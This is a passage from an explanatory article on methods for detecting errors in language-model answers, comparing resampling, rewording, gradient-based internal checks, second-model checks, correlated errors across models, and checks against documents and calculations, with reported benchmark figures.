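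For short answers, cost alone no longer seems a good reason to rule out a check. Ten extra answers and their comparisons cost less than 3 cents, which is trivial if a mistake would waste an hour of someone's time. Ten answers from Luna cost half as much as one from Sol, although they would measure Luna's uncertainty instead of Sol's. For reasoning models, an extra dollar per question is harder to justify in a general chatbot, where most questions don't matter much and many subscribers pay a flat fee.

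The benefit depends on how many errors the check catches. In the earlier worked example, the check caught 12 errors per 100 answers from the first model and two from the better one. If each check costs 2.5 cents, finding an error costs about 21 cents with the first model and $1.25 with the better one. With 10,000-token chains, it costs about $8.50 and $51. A more accurate model can therefore raise the cost of finding each error even if token prices stay the same.

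A company could instead spend the money on a stronger model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's rates for ChatGPT list as GPT-6 Pro, costs five times as much per token as Sol, so one answer from Astra costs about as much as five of the same length from Sol. Astra may avoid errors that Sol would repeat in all five samples, but its single answer comes with no warning when it is wrong.

Prices don't show whether any chatbot runs consistency checks on live conversations. Users might not notice if one did, since a company could check a small share of its traffic to monitor quality without displaying the results. A product that draws several answers in parallel might use them only to choose the best one. It would already have paid for the samples, so flagging disagreement between short answers would add only the cost of the comparisons, which is 0.1 to 0.5 cents with Luna.

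## Checks that use evidence beyond the model's repeated answers

Drawing more samples can't expose an error that a model repeats every time. To catch such an error, a check needs evidence that could contradict the model's usual answer. Rewording the question may change the answer, but it still comes from the same model. A second model may answer differently because it learned from at least partly different data. A document or a calculation can contradict both models because it doesn't depend on what either learned in training.

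### Asking the question in other words

ChatGPT kept giving the wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?", but every sample responded to the same wording. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues designed SAC3 to vary the wording as well:

1. A language model rewrites the question several times, for example as "Is 3.2 greater than pi?" A further prompt removes any version that has changed the meaning.
2. The original model answers each version several times, and so does a second model.
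3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair, scoring 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't. The program averages these scores.

The comparison includes the questions because "yes" to one question can mean the same thing as "no" to another. For example, answering "no" to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" makes the same mistake as answering "yes" to "Is pi at least 3.2?"

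SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes-or-no questions. On two sets with free-form answers it scored 0.880 and 0.772, 0.138 and 0.067 higher than a check that used only repeated answers. One of the yes-or-no sets asks whether each of 500 numbers is prime, and all of them are, so a detector that flagged every "no" would get a perfect score on that set. Without composite numbers, the set also can't show whether rewording helped the model recognize primes or just made it more likely to say yes.

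Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, measured what rewording the question adds to semantic entropy. They wrote three versions of each question, drew eight answers to each version, and calculated the entropy over all 24 answers. They also improved the grouping step. They first merged answers with very similar numerical representations, then tested the rest for entailment, and finally reconsidered borderline cases. The table gives the average AUROC over six tests, in which Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B each answered questions from TriviaQA and from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model was tested on SQuAD both with and without the passages.

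| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 |
| With rewording | 0.70 |
| With better grouping | 0.77 |
| With both | 0.79 |

Rewording alone raised the AUROC in three tests and lowered it in the other three. Combined with better grouping, it raised the AUROC for Qwen3-14B by about 0.05 on each dataset when the model answered from memory, but made almost no difference elsewhere. These tests count all errors together, so rewording may have helped more with consistent errors than the averages suggest. It also takes more computation than ordinary semantic entropy because it uses 24 answers instead of the usual ten.

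Rewording the question should detect errors best when they depend on the prompt, as when Llama 3.1 8B named the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear after a request for accuracy. It should fail when the model repeats the same error under every wording. Llama 3 8B Instruct's error about Rosa Parks, for example, stayed the same when the prompt changed, and many errors by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exams persisted after both rewording and translation.

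### Disturbing the model's internals

A program can slightly alter the numbers that represent a question inside the model, rather than rewording the question. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) developed a check of this kind in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* for what they call stubborn hallucinations, wrong answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly.

A model converts each token of a question into a list of numbers called an embedding. The check first takes the model's answer and picks out the name in it, such as Christopher Nolan in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan". It then calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight in the model's last block of layers would make that name more or less likely. After adding random noise to the question's embeddings, it calculates the gradient again. The score is

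$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr)$$

where g is the gradient without noise, g′ is the gradient with noise, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If g has length 2, a cosine of 0.95 gives a score of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.4. A higher score suggests an error.

The method rests on a hypothesis about how models learn. A well-known fact appears in many contexts in the training data, so many of the model's weights should support it, and a little noise should hardly affect the answer. Liew and colleagues think stubborn errors come from memorizing a few sparse or noisy examples. The model may be just as confident in such an answer, but the answer would depend on a precise arrangement of weights that noise easily upsets. Under this hypothesis, facts lie in flat minima of the training loss and stubborn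 errors in sharp ones. Direct measurements support this. Sharpness correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.855) and was on average 2.5 times as high for stubborn errors as for facts.

Liew and colleagues tested the method only on questions for which five answers sampled at temperature 1 largely agreed. The table gives the AUROC on this subset.

| Model and dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | Gradient method |
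|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The gradient method did better in all six cases, though barely in the last. That last row is odd because semantic entropy scored only 0.69 when the test included every kind of error, and a measure of disagreement should do worse on errors chosen for their agreement. The selection must have included many errors for which the answers still varied. Tan and colleagues used a much stricter test, on errors repeated in all 15 samples, and found a score of 0.46 for semantic entropy.

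The theory also assumes that the gradient is zero before the program adds noise. If that were true, ‖g‖ would be zero and every answer would get the same score. In practice the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its answer, so the score partly measures confidence and may work less well on the errors the model is most certain about.

The method may miss popular myths. If a model has read in hundreds of places that coughing can stop a heart attack, many of its weights may support the claim, as they would support a fact. Liew and colleagues' reasoning implies that such an error would lie in a flat minimum and escape detection. They accept that their method may also flag rare facts, which a model may have memorized from a few examples, and argue that caution is desirable when the stakes are high. But someone asking about a rare disease would then get a warning on a correct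 answer more often than someone asking about a common one.

The method works without sampling extra answers, but it requires access to the model's weights and a backward pass through part of the network, which makes it slower than ordinary use of the model. It also applies only to answers built around a name or similar entity, so it can't yet check an argument or a piece of code.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, tests a simpler internal signal, the entropy of the probabilities in the model's final layer. The study considers only answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. On these answers, agreement across ten samples was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy reached 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has 95% of the probability, entropy is higher if the other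 5% is scattered over many tokens than if it falls on a single alternative. Entropy takes almost no extra computation, but with an AUROC near 0.7, a randomly chosen wrong answer still looks safer than a randomly chosen right one about three times in ten.

### Bringing in a second model

A second model can check an answer by reading it, which takes much less computation than writing one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the second model finds each token of the answer. In their example, Llama 3 8B claims that the US entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. (The right year is 1941.) Their score is the perplexity

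$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t)\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_v(y_t)$ is the probability that the second model gives to token t after reading the question and the earlier tokens. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25, and a probability of 0.02 gives 50.

The researchers compared this score with semantic entropy and with checking whether the second model gave the same answer to the question. They used open models with up to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

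| Method | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Second model reads the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Matching answers | Second model writes one answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy | First model writes ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On three of the four tests, one answer from a second model was a better check on the first model's answer than ten more answers from the first model. The 0.90 on GSM8K partly reflects the second model's ability. In two of the pairs, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the problems, while the model it was checking solved 24% or 37%. Anyone able to run Qwen would do better to use its answers directly. Ma and Zhang found the same when they combined a weaker and a stronger model.

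The results on MMLU better support using a second model to check the first. There, the usefulness of the perplexity score did not depend on how much more accurate the second model was, and some of the best pairs were models of equal size from different families. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own token entropy.

The perplexity score fails when both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, where their accuracy differed by one point, the score had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. The score also penalizes correct answers phrased in unfamiliar words. Long solutions are difficult to check because later steps can follow correctly from a mistake. If a model uses the cylinder formula for the cone-shaped tank, the second model may assign the formula a low probability, but it will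 not do the same for the arithmetic that follows.

Tan and colleagues separated consistent errors from other kinds, which Gorbett and Jana did not do. In their cross-model probe, a second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's activations predicts whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and one from a probe on the first model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on the consistent errors in SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on a different dataset. The table averages all eight combinations of model and dataset.

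| Errors | Training data | First model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Different dataset | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Consistent | Same dataset | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Inconsistent | Different dataset | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Inconsistent | Same dataset | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The second model helped more with consistent errors than with inconsistent ones, as one would hope of outside evidence. But it was larger than the first model in all eight combinations, so part of the gain may come from its greater knowledge. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors in SciQ, size seems to have mattered more than family. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825. A probe on Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, scored 0.869, and the best weighting of the two gave the 7B probe no weight. Llama 3.1 70B, from a different family, scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination with the original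 probe. Even a small model helped, since adding Llama 3.2 3B, which scored only 0.813 alone, raised the original probe's score to 0.845.

The second model only has to read each answer once, but someone must label examples as right or wrong to train the probes. The good results for large second models are useful in practice because, if the second model's probe works almost as well alone, a company could use an open model to check answers from a commercial service without access to that service's internals.

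### Do models share their mistakes?

A second model will miss an error if it makes the same one. Tan and colleagues justified their method by the low overlap of 9.6% between the consistent errors of two models. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often agree when they are wrong. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on Hugging Face. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

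More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. According to the researchers' statistical model for Helm, when two models from different companies are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both were average in accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this.

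The 60% and the 9.6% measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors and included questions that the other answered correctly. For a check that compares answers, the share of errors it misses is

$$P(\text{B wrong}\mid\text{A wrong})\times P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong})$$

where A is the model that answered and B is the one checking it. If B gets 30% of A's errors wrong too, and 60% of those answers match, the check misses 18% of the errors. If B gets 60% of them wrong and 74% match, it misses 44%. A second model can therefore be useful on ordinary questions and much less so on hard ones.

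Ding measured both parts of this calculation for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, on only 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on six, which chance could explain. GPT-4.1 gets about half of such questions wrong, which would be roughly 23 of these 46. By that estimate, comparing GPT-4.1's answers with Sonnet's would have missed more than 40% of GPT-4.1's errors, and comparing them with Opus's would have missed about a quarter. On six questions all four models were wrong, but on one of these they all chose D where the answer key gave B, so the key may be wrong.

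Adding more models helps less than one might expect because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. The results are more encouraging for detecting errors, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which means at least one disagreed with the best model on more than four fifths of its errors. But a weak model will also disagree with many of the best model's correct answers, so flagging every disagreement among 15 models would raise many false alarms.

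A second model can also judge an answer instead of producing its own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Judges also underrate more accurate models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five specialized judges that cost 0.5% to 10% as much to run as GPT-6 Sol. The judges matched or nearly matched a general language model on factual errors and errors about a supplied text. They did worse on logical errors, often giving wrong verdicts with high confidence. Cheap judges may therefore be least reliable on long chains of reasoning, where resampling costs the most.

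Models that read each other's answers can become less independent. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six models answer 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds, showing each model some of the others' answers between rounds. Jamshidi described how false claims spread using the reproduction number from epidemiology. A false claim tends to keep spreading when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The number was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks where a few models had most of the connections.

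A set of defences lowered the overall figure to 0.81 and the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. The defences included checking claims against outside sources, but also trusting unreliable models less, limiting their influence and isolating some of them, so the improvement can't be credited to outside evidence alone. A consistency check should collect each model's answer before that model sees the other models' answers, because otherwise six matching answers may come from one model's mistake.

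### Checking against documents

A fact-checking program can split an answer into claims, search for relevant documents, and use an entailment model to test whether a document supports or contradicts each claim. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* notes that this method relies on outside knowledge, which consistency checks don't use. The program can catch an error that appears in every sample because it compares the claim with documents instead of asking the model again. A biography of Claudette Colvin would contradict the claim about Rosa Parks however often the model repeated it.

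Comparing a claim with retrieved documents is also cheap. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, checking it against five 500-token passages would cost about 0.025 cents, plus the cost of the search. The search may still miss a relevant document, or the entailment model may misjudge whether a document supports the claim.

Many systems instead search before the model answers and put the documents in its prompt. This can prevent errors, but it may make the remaining ones harder to find by resampling. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3 8B on SQuAD questions without the passage and 0.61 with it. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.53. The figures with the passage are less certain because the models made few errors when they had it. A plausible reason for the decline is that every sample draws on the same text, so an error in the passage, or a misreading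 of it, can recur across samples.

In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that retrieve documents, models from three companies agreed with each other at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time when all the retrieved text was false. Resampling or adding a second model doesn't help if every answer is based on the same false documents. *TriShieldRAG* recommends a design in which a model answers from each document separately and the program then combines the answers. This prevents one false document from affecting how the model reads the others, but the design still fails if most of the documents repeat the same falsehood.

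False claims can also be repeated widely without an attack. A model may have learned a myth from the same web pages that a search would return, so the search would only confirm the error. Someone checking the false claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires might find many posts repeating it, but the police's own figures would be better evidence. A fact-checking program should therefore trace claims to their origin and count ten copies of one report as a single source.

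### Checking by calculation

Some answers can be checked without documents. A program can test whether 3691 is prime by dividing it by the 17 primes up to 59, because any factor above its square root (about 60.8) would be paired with one below it. None of the 17 divides it exactly, so it is prime. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 2 and dividing by 13 leaves 12, so the test also shows that the factors the model listed are wrong. The calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second, and its result does not depend on how confident the model was.

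On Ma and Zhang's competition maths questions, running programs also corrected more wrong votes than further reasoning did. But running a program doesn't check the assumptions behind the arithmetic. If a model writes code for the cone-shaped tank with the formula for a cylinder, the program will return 141.4 cubic metres, and eight programs with the same formula will agree. Adding up the volumes of many thin horizontal slices of the tank could expose the mistake, because this test doesn't use the formula. It would still miss the mistake if the model had misread the tank's shape.

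Proof assistants are programs that go further by rejecting any step in a formal proof that doesn't follow from the ones before it. But a person or, often, a model first has to translate the question into formal language. If the translation is wrong, the proof may be valid but answer a different question.
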